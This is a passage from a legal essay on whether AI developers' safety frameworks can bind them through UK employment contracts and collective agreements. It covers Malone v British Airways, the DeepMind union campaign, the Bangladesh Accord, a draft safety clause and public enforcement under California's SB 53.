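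He added that, even if he was wrong, he would have refused a court order (an injunction) to restore the old numbers. He concluded from the airline's evidence on cost, planning and reorganisation that such an order could jeopardise its financial recovery, a risk that far outweighed the benefit to Malone. The cuts had also been in force for nearly three months, and he thought an order based on the loosely drafted agreement would be difficult to write and police. He would have awarded Malone nominal damages, a token sum, because she had offered no evidence of loss.

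About 60% of the claimants had newer contracts that let the airline make "reasonable changes" to any term. Malone's contract had no such clause, so the judge used the contract of a colleague, Tanya Cumming, who had joined in 1997. He accepted that he should read the clause against the airline, which had written it. He then asked whether it was reasonable to set crew numbers without the union's agreement, and whether the new numbers were reasonable in themselves.

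He answered yes to both. The airline was in serious financial trouble and the talks had stopped. The new numbers were not drastic, and the savings might help to protect jobs and pay. But he said he would have decided against the airline on the union's agreement if it had made the same change in earlier years, when it faced no financial emergency and the crew had effective representation. On that reasoning, a developer with a similar clause could not rely on it to drop a safeguard whenever it liked. It would have to show why the change was reasonable at the time, and wanting to release a model before a competitor is not obviously comparable to the airline's position in 2009.

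### The Court of Appeal's different reasoning

The crew lost again in November 2010, but the Court of Appeal did not adopt the trial judge's reasons. Lady Justice Smith, with whom the other two judges agreed, said the criticisms from the crew's barrister, John Hendy, "have force", and considered the question afresh.

Smith criticised how the trial judge had applied the test from *Keeley*, the staff handbook case. He had asked whether the crew numbers could sensibly have been set out in Malone's contract, but the test required him to suppose they were already there. She also thought he had strayed into "dangerous territory" by mentioning evidence from a former airline negotiator, who said he had never considered the numbers legally binding. She rejected the suggestion that section 7.1 was only an aspiration. Its language "gave a definite undertaking", and the question was whether the airline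 had given that undertaking to each employee.

To answer it, she went through the rest of the agreement. She thought an individual could enforce the limits on monthly working hours, mainly by refusing to work the excess hours, and could also enforce the higher pay for working in a higher grade. But she thought nobody could enforce a promise to make "every effort" to publish rosters 28 days ahead. Since enforceable and unenforceable provisions were mixed together, sometimes in the same section, the provisions around section 7.1 did not settle its status. This reasoning was more favourable to the crew than that in *Alexander*, where the unsuitable clauses around the seniority rule counted heavily against it.

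Smith found several points in the crew's favour. Cutting crew numbers must have some effect on each person's workload, although she understood the trial judge to have found the effect neither very frequent nor very serious. The airline had negotiated crew numbers as part of deals on pay and productivity. Under a separate agreement on disruption, crew received extra pay if they had to fly one person short. She regarded this as an implied admission that crew numbers affected how hard people worked.

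Against this, the airline's barrister, Bruce Carr, argued that individual enforcement would bring anarchy, because one or two uncooperative people could ground an aircraft. Smith was not greatly impressed by this argument at the hearing, because no crew member had refused to fly with the reduced crew and the airline could probably find a willing substitute for one who did.

She changed her mind on reflection. If section 7.1 was a term of each contract, crew members could refuse to fly "with impunity" whenever the airline broke it. Three or four refusals at short notice might be difficult to cover. In the case's figures, a 747 that used to carry 15 crew would carry 14 without the purser. If three of them refused to board, 11 would remain, one below the legal minimum, so the aircraft could not leave however much the airline reduced its service.

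Smith called these consequences "so serious as to be unthinkable". She meant that the airline and the union, if asked during the negotiations, would immediately have said that they did not intend section 7.1 to have that effect. She concluded that section 7.1 was an undertaking to the cabin crew collectively, meant partly to protect jobs and partly to protect the crews from excessive demands. In her view it was binding "only in honour", although the airline risked industrial action if it broke the undertaking.

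The airline had conceded that if it rostered a crew below the legal minimum, it would break the law and probably also its duties as an employer, and the crew could refuse to fly.

Smith also disagreed with the trial judge about an injunction. She thought that if there had been a breach, damages would have been an inadequate remedy because the crew would have had to sue repeatedly for small sums. She would have addressed the inconvenience to the airline by giving it several months' notice rather than refusing the injunction. She declined to rule on the "reasonable changes" clause. Her view on the injunction and the trial judge's view on the clause were both hypothetical, since both courts found no breach.

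Thompsons Solicitors' *Malone and ors v British Airways plc*, a comment from a firm that acts for trade unions, says the court "put the cart before the horse". The firm thinks judges should not refuse to enforce a term because they dislike the consequences. This is a little unfair to Smith, who found the wording unclear and used the consequences as evidence of what the parties meant. A better criticism might be that she did not discuss whether the crew could have had a claim to damages, or to a declaration that the airline was in breach, without also having a right to stay off the aircraft.

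### Individual terms and collective terms

Smith's distinction between a promise to each employee and a promise to all of them together had come up before. Hansard (1986) records an MP asking ministers about the National Coal Board's "abandonment" of the coal industry's conciliation scheme, which dated from the nationalisation of the mines. The Board's break with the miners' union also led to *National Coal Board v National Union of Mineworkers*, in which Mr Justice Scott had to decide whether the conciliation arrangements were part of each miner's contract.

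He held that they were not, and accepted a distinction that the Coal Board's barrister had proposed. Terms fixing pay, hours or the steps an employer must take before dismissing someone are suitable for an individual's contract, but machinery for settling disputes in the industry through talks or arbitration is not. So a procedure can be an individual term if the employer has to follow it when dealing with a particular person, as with the absence triggers in *Sparks*. A procedure by which a developer's safety committee reviews a model and reports to the board looks more like the machinery for settling disputes.

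The promise of no compulsory redundancy in *Kaur v MG Rover* sounded as if it was made to individuals. It was in a 1997 agreement, and Mrs Kaur's contract said that her employment was in accordance with collective agreements "where appropriate". In March 2003 Rover threatened her and about 100 other employees with compulsory redundancy, according to Thompsons Solicitors. She won at trial, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in November 2004.

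Lord Justice Keene gave three reasons for treating the promise as an aspiration. The sentence before it described keeping everyone who wanted to stay as "an objective". The promise referred back to an earlier agreement, and he had already found that similar statements in that agreement were not contractual. A later paragraph said that Rover would reduce its workforce "with the co-operation of all employees", so whether it could keep the promise to Kaur depended on what other people did. He accepted that Rover had given the assurance as part of a bargain with the unions, but thought this had no bearing on whether it belonged in an individual's contract.

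Brightmine reports that the court said Rover's right to dismiss Kaur by giving notice would not have overridden the promise if the promise had been part of her contract. If a court followed this approach, a general clause letting a developer run its business as it sees fit might not be enough to defeat a safety promise incorporated into an employee's contract.

In *Moray Hamilton v Fife Council* (2021), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, the claimant taught religious and moral education. The council had told her that her department had too many staff and that she was the one liable to be transferred. Under a collective agreement, the council would normally advertise a permanent post, except when there were teachers "designated surplus". In August 2017 the council nevertheless advertised a permanent post in her department. She resigned the next month and later argued that the advertisement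 was a serious breach of her contract.

Unlike the trial judge in *Malone*, Lord Fairley began from a finding that the agreement was part of the employee's contract. He still held that this provision gave her no individual right, because it referred to "teachers" in the plural and did not specify when any one of them could rely on it. He reasoned that if she was right, a surplus teacher could get a court order to stop the council from advertising a job the teacher had no intention of applying for. He saw the provision as a broad statement of what the council and the union expected to happen.

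Hamilton also relied on the duty of trust and confidence. Courts imply this duty into every employment contract, and it forbids an employer to damage the working relationship without good reason. The argument failed because the council had acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for advertising the post. If an AI developer broke its framework, an employee might try the same argument. The developer would then have to justify its decision, but not to show that it had kept to the framework.

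Brodie thinks the courts were too cautious in *Kaur*, *Malone* and *Hamilton*. The aptness test does not always favour employers, though. In a 2019 wages dispute, an employer tried to rely on a union agreement that cut the rate for some overtime from time and a half to single time. The Employment Appeal Tribunal allowed the employee's appeal, holding that the revised term was not apt for incorporation even though his contract expressly incorporated the collective agreement. Since pay is the standard example of an individual term, the result shows that the test's outcome can be hard to predict.

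### From crew numbers to model releases

Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model with a certain dangerous capability until particular safeguards are in place. This commitment resembles the agreed crew numbers in several ways. An employer can pay one employee correctly and underpay another, but it can only keep or break this commitment for all of them at once. The commitment also concerns the product the company sells, and it often goes further than the law requires.

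A rule on when the company may train a model has the same features. It would affect many engineers' daily work, since they might have to stop a large project, but so would a decision to cancel the project because it cost too much.

The staff would also lack most of what helped the crew. A union had negotiated the crew numbers, and the airline had never before changed them without the union's consent. The crew's contracts expressly incorporated the collective agreements. The agreement set an exact number for each aircraft, and the airline paid crew extra if they had to fly one person short during disruption. Developers probably don't pay their engineers extra for each safety test they skip. The crew lost despite all this, so a court is unlikely to be more generous to someone relying on a document that the company wrote mainly for governments and the public.

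*Kaur* and *Malone* also give a developer two lines of defence. If a firm sentence in the framework appears among statements of aims and intentions, the developer can argue, as Rover did, that the sentence is only an aspiration. If the sentence is too definite for that, the developer can accept that it made a promise but deny making it to each employee. *Hamilton* would support this second defence unless the framework specified when an employee could invoke it.

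The airline's concession about the legal minimum also supports the developer's position. Crew members could refuse to fly with fewer staff than the law required, but they had no individual right to the higher number set by agreement. By analogy, an engineer told to take part in an unlawful release would be in a much stronger position than one whose employer had broken only its own framework. Even then, the analogy is imperfect, because part of the concession rested on the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. That duty protects people at work, and releasing a model does not normally endanger the engineer who worked on it.

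One difference from *Malone* does not clearly favour either side. The airline made its collective promise to an organised group that could strike if the airline broke it, and the crew did strike. If a developer's staff have no union, nobody can hold the company to a promise that binds it only in honour. The staff might say that this makes individual enforcement more necessary. The developer would reply that it never promised the staff anything. This is probably the better legal argument, because the courts were looking for what the parties intended, not for whether employees had another way to enforce the promise.

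### One researcher and one steward

The crew lost mainly because Smith thought the airline and the union could not have meant to let a few people stop a flight. Whether a court would reason the same way about one researcher blocking a model's release depends on whether the researcher wants to refuse to work on the release or to get a court order stopping it.

A researcher's refusal to work would usually do less damage than an aircrew member's. A flight has a departure time and a legal minimum crew, so three absences can keep hundreds of passengers on the ground. A release does not normally depend on a set number of researchers being present. If one of them declines to help, the company can give the task to a colleague or wait. A small team with rare expertise could cause more trouble, but the company would generally have more time to respond than an airline has before take-off.

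A court order would be far more disruptive. It could keep a product from every customer, perhaps for months, at the request of one employee out of thousands. But the employee could not stop anything alone, since a judge would first have to find a breach and then decide whether an order was appropriate. Smith feared people who could act by themselves, at once and with impunity. When she considered an injunction, which a judge would control, she was less worried than the trial judge about the inconvenience to the airline.

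An employee could also point out that the airline's agreement treated flying with too few crew as better than not flying. If a crew was short of people away from base, the airline had to make every effort to find a replacement, but if it failed, the flight would leave with a reduced service. A developer that publicly commits not to release a model unless its risks are below a threshold has said it would rather hold the model back, so it can hardly argue that doing so is unthinkable.

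The consequences of not enforcing the promise differ as well. The crew faced harder work and more stress on some flights, while the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to avoid severe risks. If a court uses consequences to work out what the parties meant, it should arguably consider what might follow from a release as well as from a delay.

Both arguments show that a developer may well have meant to stop some releases, but not that it meant to let any employee insist on it. Smith's test was what the parties would have said if someone had raised the question during negotiations. If a recruit had asked whether every member of staff could go to court to halt a launch, the developer would almost certainly have said no, and most recruits would probably have expected that answer. The answer would be even clearer if the framework gave the decision to named executives or to the board.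 So the developer would probably win on this point, as the airline did, but because nothing suggests that it gave individual employees the power to block a release, not because blocking one is unthinkable.

This reasoning applies to ambiguous wording. Smith relied on it because she could not tell whether section 7.1 let an individual enforce it. If a contract clearly gave a particular employee that right, a court would have much less room to ask what the parties must have intended.

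### Working conditions and the people who do the testing

John Hendy, arguing for the crew, replied that the main test should be whether a provision affects working conditions. In his view, a provision that does is likely to be suitable for an individual's contract. A provision is not suitable if it is too vague, expresses only a policy or an aspiration, or deals with a collective matter such as conciliation.

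The airline's barrister did not reject this test, but he said the court should also ask whether the provision was really collective, read the words in their context, and prefer a meaning that made business sense. Hendy did not object, and Smith saw no disagreement between the two sides about the law, only about the result. As Hendy took the judges through the agreement, he also had to accept that some of its provisions were only policy or were plainly collective.

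The test would not help most employees of an AI developer. A salesperson's working day is much the same whether or not the latest model met the company's threshold. The test is more promising for the researchers who check models for dangerous capabilities, because the framework describes their work. Suppose a framework promises six weeks of testing and the company allows two. The testers must do the same work in a third of the time, or approve a model they have not properly examined. This is quite like serving a full aircraft with one fewer purser, and Smith accepted that such an effect points towards an enforceable term. Only a small group of specialists would hold the right, which also makes anarchy less plausible.

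But the crew had proved an effect on their working conditions. The trial judge also accepted that they were proud of the service they gave, and that struggling to keep it up with fewer people caused "exhaustion, stress and frustration". Both courts took this evidence seriously, but neither found that it turned the agreed crew numbers into individual rights. Safety researchers would probably complain of much the same thing if the company cut their testing time.

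The test is even less useful for challenging the release itself. By that stage the researchers have done their work and reported the results. If managers then release the model anyway, they have overruled their advisers without changing anybody's hours or workload. It would be different if managers told a researcher to certify that the model had passed tests it had not passed, because that would change what the company required of that person.

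Smith's remark about rosters may be of more practical use. She found it hard to imagine a crew member suing to enforce the rules on roster changes. But if the airline disciplined someone for refusing to work an altered roster, that person might be able to rely on the airline's breach of the rules as a defence. A researcher disciplined for refusing to approve a model before the required tests were finished could try a similar defence. The crew's contracts expressly incorporated the agreement containing the roster rules, so the researcher's position would be weaker without a similar clause. Even so, the framework would be good evidence of what the company had told the researcher to do, and the court would not need to find that the researcher could have stopped the release.

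## The view that commitments must be written in deliberately, through a union or an express clause

The High Court judge in *Malone* wrote a workable term on crew numbers in one sentence, but found for the airline because the contract contained no such term. One practical conclusion is that staff who want a safety commitment to bind their employer should get it into their contracts in plain words, either through a union or in a clause the company agrees with each employee, rather than look for promises to themselves in documents meant for governments and the public.

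Under this view, courts would only have to enforce clear contract terms, which they do every day. Even in *Alexander*, where the employees lost, the judge said that clear and specific words could have led to the opposite result. Getting the employer to agree is difficult, as staff at Google DeepMind in London are finding.

### The campaign at Google DeepMind

Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers, are acting for the DeepMind staff. On 5 May 2026 they asked the company to recognise them for collective bargaining. Computer Weekly reports that their letter gave management ten working days to agree, or to take another step such as mediated talks, before the unions began the legal process to force recognition.

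The week after the Pentagon announced new AI agreements, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) said that staff wanted Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". But the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that the union's members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek recognition. Both statements can be true, since the union had polled only its own members.

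Management replied on 19 May, the tenth working day. It refused recognition but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. Under UK rules, the offer gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), which decides claims for recognition.

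They applied on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, says a series of meetings had left staff feeling that the company was not taking them seriously. John Chadfield of the CWU told WIRED that management had passed the matter to its personnel staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company's spokesman, Tom Hewett, replied that it had acted in good faith throughout and listened to employees on both sides.

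A change in the law on 6 April 2026 made the ballot easier to win. A union now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Previously the yes votes also had to come from at least 40% of the workers in the group. In a group of 1,200, that meant at least 480 yes votes. Under the new rule, if 500 of them vote, 251 yes votes are enough.

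On 1 December the vote had not yet taken place, and Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, said only that it would happen "soon". The organisers hoped for a turnout of more than half. Steinhorn puts the number of staff at 1,200, while WIRED reported roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles. If the two sides cannot agree on who belongs in the group, the CAC will have to decide.

The staff want an independent body to oversee the company's ethics and a right of "moral refusal", which would let them decline to work on certain projects. WIRED reports that they also plan to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Their campaign began after Google's parent company dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons.

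These demands are mostly about how customers use the technology, rather than the dangerous capabilities that safety frameworks cover. But they raise much the same legal problem, because the staff are asking for a say in which work the company does and on what conditions.

### What the company would have to discuss

Winning the ballot would not oblige DeepMind to negotiate about any of these demands. When the law imposes recognition, Schedule A1 to the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* narrows the usual definition of collective bargaining to "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays". The parties can agree to add other subjects, but the employer can refuse.

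According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that they can negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over which contracts or technologies they work on. This account is second-hand, and the company may have put it more carefully. The argument is largely right about what the law can force the company to discuss, but it would be wrong if it meant that the company was not allowed to discuss anything else.

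The unions seem to have understood from the start that they could use the law to gain recognition, but would then have to persuade the company to discuss military contracts or model safety. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that a DeepMind spokesperson described the declined request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, part of a wider campaign at the company, lists the same subjects.

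Prospect, a different union, faces the same limit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let Prospect recruit in its UK offices, and that the union hopes to win recognition and a say over how the company introduces AI. If Prospect won recognition, Google would have to negotiate over pay, but probably not over the introduction of AI, except where it affected pay, hours or holidays.

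The airline Jet2 and its pilots' union disputed how broadly to read "pay, hours and holidays", the compulsory subjects of bargaining. According to the National Archives' text of *British Airline Pilots' Association v Jet2.com Ltd*, the earliest versions of the Bill used the broad definition in section 178, so Parliament chose the narrow one deliberately. The pilots' contracts did not specify how many hours they would fly in a given period, according to Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers. The union wanted to negotiate about rosters, but the airline said they were not a compulsory subject. The High Court largely agreed with the airline in 2015. In 2017 the Court of Appeal took a broader view and accepted that negotiations about hours could cover rostering, even where the result would not be a term of each pilot's contract.

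A union at DeepMind could use that ruling to press for part of what its members want. Whether a researcher who declines a project keeps their full salary and bonus appears to be a question about pay, so the company might have to discuss the financial consequences of refusing work, even if it would not discuss the right to refuse. A contract with a defence ministry, or the date of a model's release, is much harder to connect to anybody's pay, hours or holidays.

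The law also requires a company only to negotiate, not to concede anything. If the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) imposes a method, which in Jet2's case included a joint negotiating body and a seven-stage procedure. The CAC's *Method Decision* in another case explains that an imposed method takes effect as a legally binding contract, and that either side can ask a court to order the other to follow it. Schedule A1 also limits an imposed method to pay, hours and holidays, even if the parties have agreed to bargain about more.

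Similarly, a union is normally protected from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters on a list much like the one in section 178. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

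DeepMind's staff are asking for a term very like Lord Denning's. In a 1982 shipping case, however, Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment by demanding that the employer write the issue into people's contracts. A demand for a right to refuse work should still count as being about employment, because it concerns what the employees themselves must do, but a demand that Google cancel a military contract might not.

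### Whether a safety agreement is a collective agreement

Suppose DeepMind signed an agreement with the unions that dealt only with models, such as a promise not to release any model above a certain level of capability until outside experts had tested it. Section 178 of the 1992 Act would cover the agreement only if it related to at least one matter on the section's list. The most promising matters are terms and conditions of employment, the allocation of work, and procedures for consultation.

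The release promise does not clearly fall under any of these. The unions could argue that it affects the duties of the people who run the tests, but nearly every business decision changes somebody's duties, so on that reading the list would exclude almost nothing. The ethics body that the staff want may not qualify either, because the Act covers procedures only if they relate to another matter on the list. A body that ruled on whether an employee could refuse a project would qualify, but one that only reviewed models probably would not. No court appears to have decided the point.

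Falling outside section 178 could help the unions, because the section 179 presumption applies only to collective agreements. Ordinary contract law would therefore govern a pure safety agreement. The unions would have to show that its terms were definite, that both sides meant it to be legally binding, and that they had given the company something in return. They could avoid the last requirement by using a deed, a formal document that binds without any exchange. Intention would be the main uncertainty, since the judge in the *Ford* case found no such intention even before Parliament had created a presumption.

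If the unions added to the agreement a right for staff to refuse certain work, the whole document would probably become a collective agreement, because that right relates to terms and conditions of employment and section 178 requires only one such matter. The section 179 presumption would then apply, and the unions could no longer sue over the release promise, though they might have been able to before.

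A sentence in the collective agreement stating that the parties intend it to be legally enforceable would make it binding. If the sentence covers only some parts of the agreement, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* makes the rest conclusively not binding, so a careless list could leave out the most important promise. If a court later decided that the document was not a collective agreement, the sentence would still be good evidence that both sides meant it to be binding. A union has no obvious reason to leave the sentence out, except that the employer might refuse to sign.

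### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. Many brands that bought from Bangladesh already had voluntary codes of conduct for their suppliers, and private auditors had visited factories in the building. The following month a group of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with the international union federations IndustriALL and UNI and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

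The Accord was much more specific than a code of conduct. Independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish their findings, and each brand had to require its suppliers to make repairs by a deadline. If a supplier refused, the brand had to stop doing business with it. The brands also agreed to negotiate terms that let the factories afford the repairs. Workers who had good reason to think a building unsafe could refuse to enter it and still be paid.

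A dispute went first to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then take the matter to binding arbitration, and the winner could ask the courts of the losing party's home country to enforce the award.

The federations used this clause twice, bringing claims in 2016 against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs in time or helped to make the repairs affordable. The brands argued that the claims could not proceed because the steps required before arbitration were incomplete. In September 2017 the tribunal rejected that argument but kept the brands' names confidential.

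Both brands then settled, so the tribunal never decided whether either had broken the Accord. The second agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers. The claims still forced two companies to spend money on a safety promise they had allegedly neglected, which is more than anyone has achieved in court with an AI developer's safety framework.

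The brands made their promises in the Accord directly to the unions, so it did not depend on the garment workers' employment contracts, which were with the factories. AI developers could do the same, and the unions would not have to show that the promise had become a term of anyone's employment contract. The unions would want to include the statement that section 179 requires, in case an English court treated the document as a collective agreement.

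The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the Accord protected the workers whom the unions represented, which gave the unions an obvious reason to spend money on enforcing it. A union of AI researchers would be suing mainly for the benefit of other people, and its members might reasonably prefer it to spend their subscriptions on bargaining for better pay. The DeepMind campaign suggests that some researchers care enough to support such suits anyway, though it isn't yet clear how many.

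### The promises that DeepMind has put in its contracts

DeepMind already uses express terms to control what its staff say about it. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023, resigned in October 2026 in protest at the company's military contracts. She also made public its employment agreement for researchers. According to Steinhorn, the agreement contains a non-disparagement clause that bars employees from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind for life.

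Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked into other frontier developers and found none with such a restrictive clause. In early November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration among the London staff over the restrictions. The Polish technology site Spider's Web reported in *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) that employees were demanding a right to warn the public. Steinhorn writes that by 1 December the company was looking to amend the clause in existing contracts as well as new ones.

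The clause could not lawfully silence staff altogether. UK law overrides any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, which is a report of certain kinds of wrongdoing that an employer may not punish a worker for making. But much criticism of a company's ethics would not qualify, and an employee who is unsure whether theirs does may keep quiet.

When the company wanted a lasting promise from its researchers, it put the promise in their contracts, but it made its own promises about model safety in a public framework. The planned amendment also suggests that changing a term for hundreds of people at once is practical. Both sides must agree to a contract change, but few employees would object to a term that improved their position.

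### A model clause

An express safety clause could be fairly short. The version below assumes that the contract defines a "covered model", lists the required tests in a schedule, and names an outside body as the "safety trustee".

> (1) The Employee may refuse to work on the release of a Covered Model until the Company has completed every test in the Schedule. The Company will not dismiss or discipline the Employee, or reduce the Employee's pay or bonus, for refusing. (2) The Company will not release a Covered Model, and will ensure that no other company in its group does so, until the Company has completed every test in the Schedule and sent the written results to the Safety Trustee. (3) The Safety Trustee may enforce clauses 1 and 2 against the Company under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. The Company and the Employee may not change or remove these clauses without the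 Safety Trustee's written consent.

The right to refuse work is the most likely to bind in practice. It concerns the employee's own duties and treatment, as the absence triggers in *Sparks* did, and it specifies who may use it and when. The employee could exercise it without a court order and, if the company stopped their pay, could claim a definite sum, as the Metro workers did in *Nexus*. The court in *Malone* ruled as it did because it feared grounded flights, but that concern would carry little weight against such clear words.

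The clause is narrower than the "moral refusal" that DeepMind's staff want. A court could check whether the company has completed a list of tests more easily than it could decide whether a researcher's objection to a project was a moral one. The company would also worry that people might use a right of moral refusal to avoid dull work. A union could avoid some of these problems by listing the kinds of project that staff may refuse, such as work on weapons, so that nobody has to judge an employee's conscience.

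The company's duty not to release a model would probably be a binding term too. Courts use the aptness test mainly to decide which parts of another document have entered a contract, so an employer would struggle to argue that a promise written in the contract itself was never meant to be part of it. But the employee might get little if the company broke the promise, since the employee would rarely lose money and a judge might hesitate to hold back a product.

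Another problem is that an employment contract binds only the employer, which may not be the company that decides on a release. DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet. The words about other companies in the group would make the employer liable if its parent released the model early, but they would not bind the parent. The Accord avoided this problem because the brands signed it themselves, and a union with enough bargaining power would ask the parent company to sign as well.

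The trustee should be able to enforce the clause if the clause is otherwise enforceable. Because the contract names the trustee and expressly lets it sue, the long argument in *PCSU* about the parties' unstated intentions would not arise. The trustee could hold the company to its promise but could not force a researcher to refuse work, because the 1999 Act does not let a third party enforce an employment contract against the employee.

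The trustee has to be a person or organisation that can sue in its own name, which an internal ethics committee usually can't. A union would qualify, and so would the independent oversight body that DeepMind's staff want, provided the company set it up as a separate legal entity. But that body's power to sue would be of little use if the company could cut off its funding or replace its directors.

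A union could negotiate the same words for everyone in a collective agreement. Each employee's contract would then need a bridging clause referring specifically to the safety terms, because a general reference to collective agreements was not enough for the cabin crew in *Malone*. If the collective agreement also stated that it was legally enforceable, the union could sue on it directly, without relying on the 1999 Act.

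### Why a developer might agree

The obvious reason for a developer to refuse is that the clause would limit its freedom to set aside its own framework, by making it answer to its staff and an outside trustee. Even a developer that is sincere about the framework may not want a judge deciding whether it has finished a test. It would also worry about a rival releasing a similar model while it waited.

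DeepMind's staff have some bargaining power. They told Steinhorn that researchers are hard to replace, that the company worries about losing them, and that it has not had layoffs in years. Liguori thought that the AI companies could not withstand a strike, though she did not think one was close. These claims come from people who want the union to succeed. They also think the advantage may not last, and want to organise before companies can say that automation has made researchers replaceable.

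Giving such people a right to refuse work might be an easy way to keep them, because reassigning a project may harm the company less than a public resignation. A binding duty not to release a model would restrict the company more, but it could also give governments and large customers more reason to trust the company's promise, since the company could not quietly drop it. The duty would restrict a developer less if it already intended to complete the tests.

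The history of the Accord suggests that these reasons are often not enough. An earlier version was open for signature in 2012 and would have taken effect once four companies joined. Only two did, the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo. More than 200 companies signed the later version, but only after Rana Plaza collapsed and their competitors were signing too. Even then, Gap objected to the legal liability. Gap and Walmart helped set up a separate scheme that gave unions no comparable power to take them to arbitration.

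A developer is therefore more likely to accept the parts of the clause that burden it least. DeepMind is reportedly ready to loosen its restrictions on criticism, while still disputing that staff can bargain over which technologies they work on. A limited right to refuse work falls between these two demands, and may be the most a union could win unless there is a disaster or the leading developers reach a joint agreement.

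## The view that public authorities should do the enforcing

The main argument for having public authorities enforce safety commitments is that even a well-drafted clause in an employment contract would leave the public dependent on a company's staff to enforce it. If a developer releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will have no such contract to rely on. Public authorities already enforce safety rules for aircraft and medicines, and California, New York and the European Union have all moved some way towards doing the same for AI.

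### Who bears the risk and who owns the shares

An employer and an employee can normally agree to drop a term from their contract without the consent of the people it protects. An outside trustee who must consent to any change reduces this problem, but only if the company accepts one. A statute avoids the problem because a company cannot pay its staff to release it from a legal duty.

Employees may also want the release to go ahead. Developers often pay them partly in shares, and holding back a model can lower the value of those shares. If an engineer owned $2 million in shares and a long delay cut their value by 5% (invented figures), enforcing the commitment would cost the engineer $100,000 plus legal fees, and nearly all the benefit would go to strangers.

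Companies can use equity to keep employees quiet even after they leave. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says that OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms and giving up equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred them for life from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. When this came out in 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the provisions from future contracts.

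The argument from equity suggests that most employees won't sue, but a contract claim needs only one who will, and some OpenAI staff protested publicly about the exit terms. The better objection to relying on employees is that public safety should not depend on whether such a person exists, works on the right team and can afford a lawyer.

### How well companies kept their promises to the White House

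Public enforcement would be less necessary if companies reliably kept their voluntary promises. The most systematic evidence on whether they do is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

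The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to publish anything.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but that is too high to be consistent with its own company scores.) The promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws had the second-lowest average, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

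These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could guard its model weights well without disclosing how, and score zero. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies that made no audio or images passed most of the indicators on watermarking them, which helped raise the watermarking average to 92%.

So we cannot tell from the study how many promises the companies broke. But for nearly half of the promises, an outsider using public documents could not confirm that the companies had kept them. I don't think this proves bad faith, but it is a good argument for giving somebody the power to demand unpublished documents.

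Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest design. The ratings are one person's judgement. Rost included the commitments because they were the arrangement operating for the most capable systems, but that description is already becoming out of date because several governments have turned parts of them into law.

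### California's SB 53

The clearest example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

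According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply makes the framework binding, which an employee would struggle to do through a contract. A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, whether or not it promised its staff anything.

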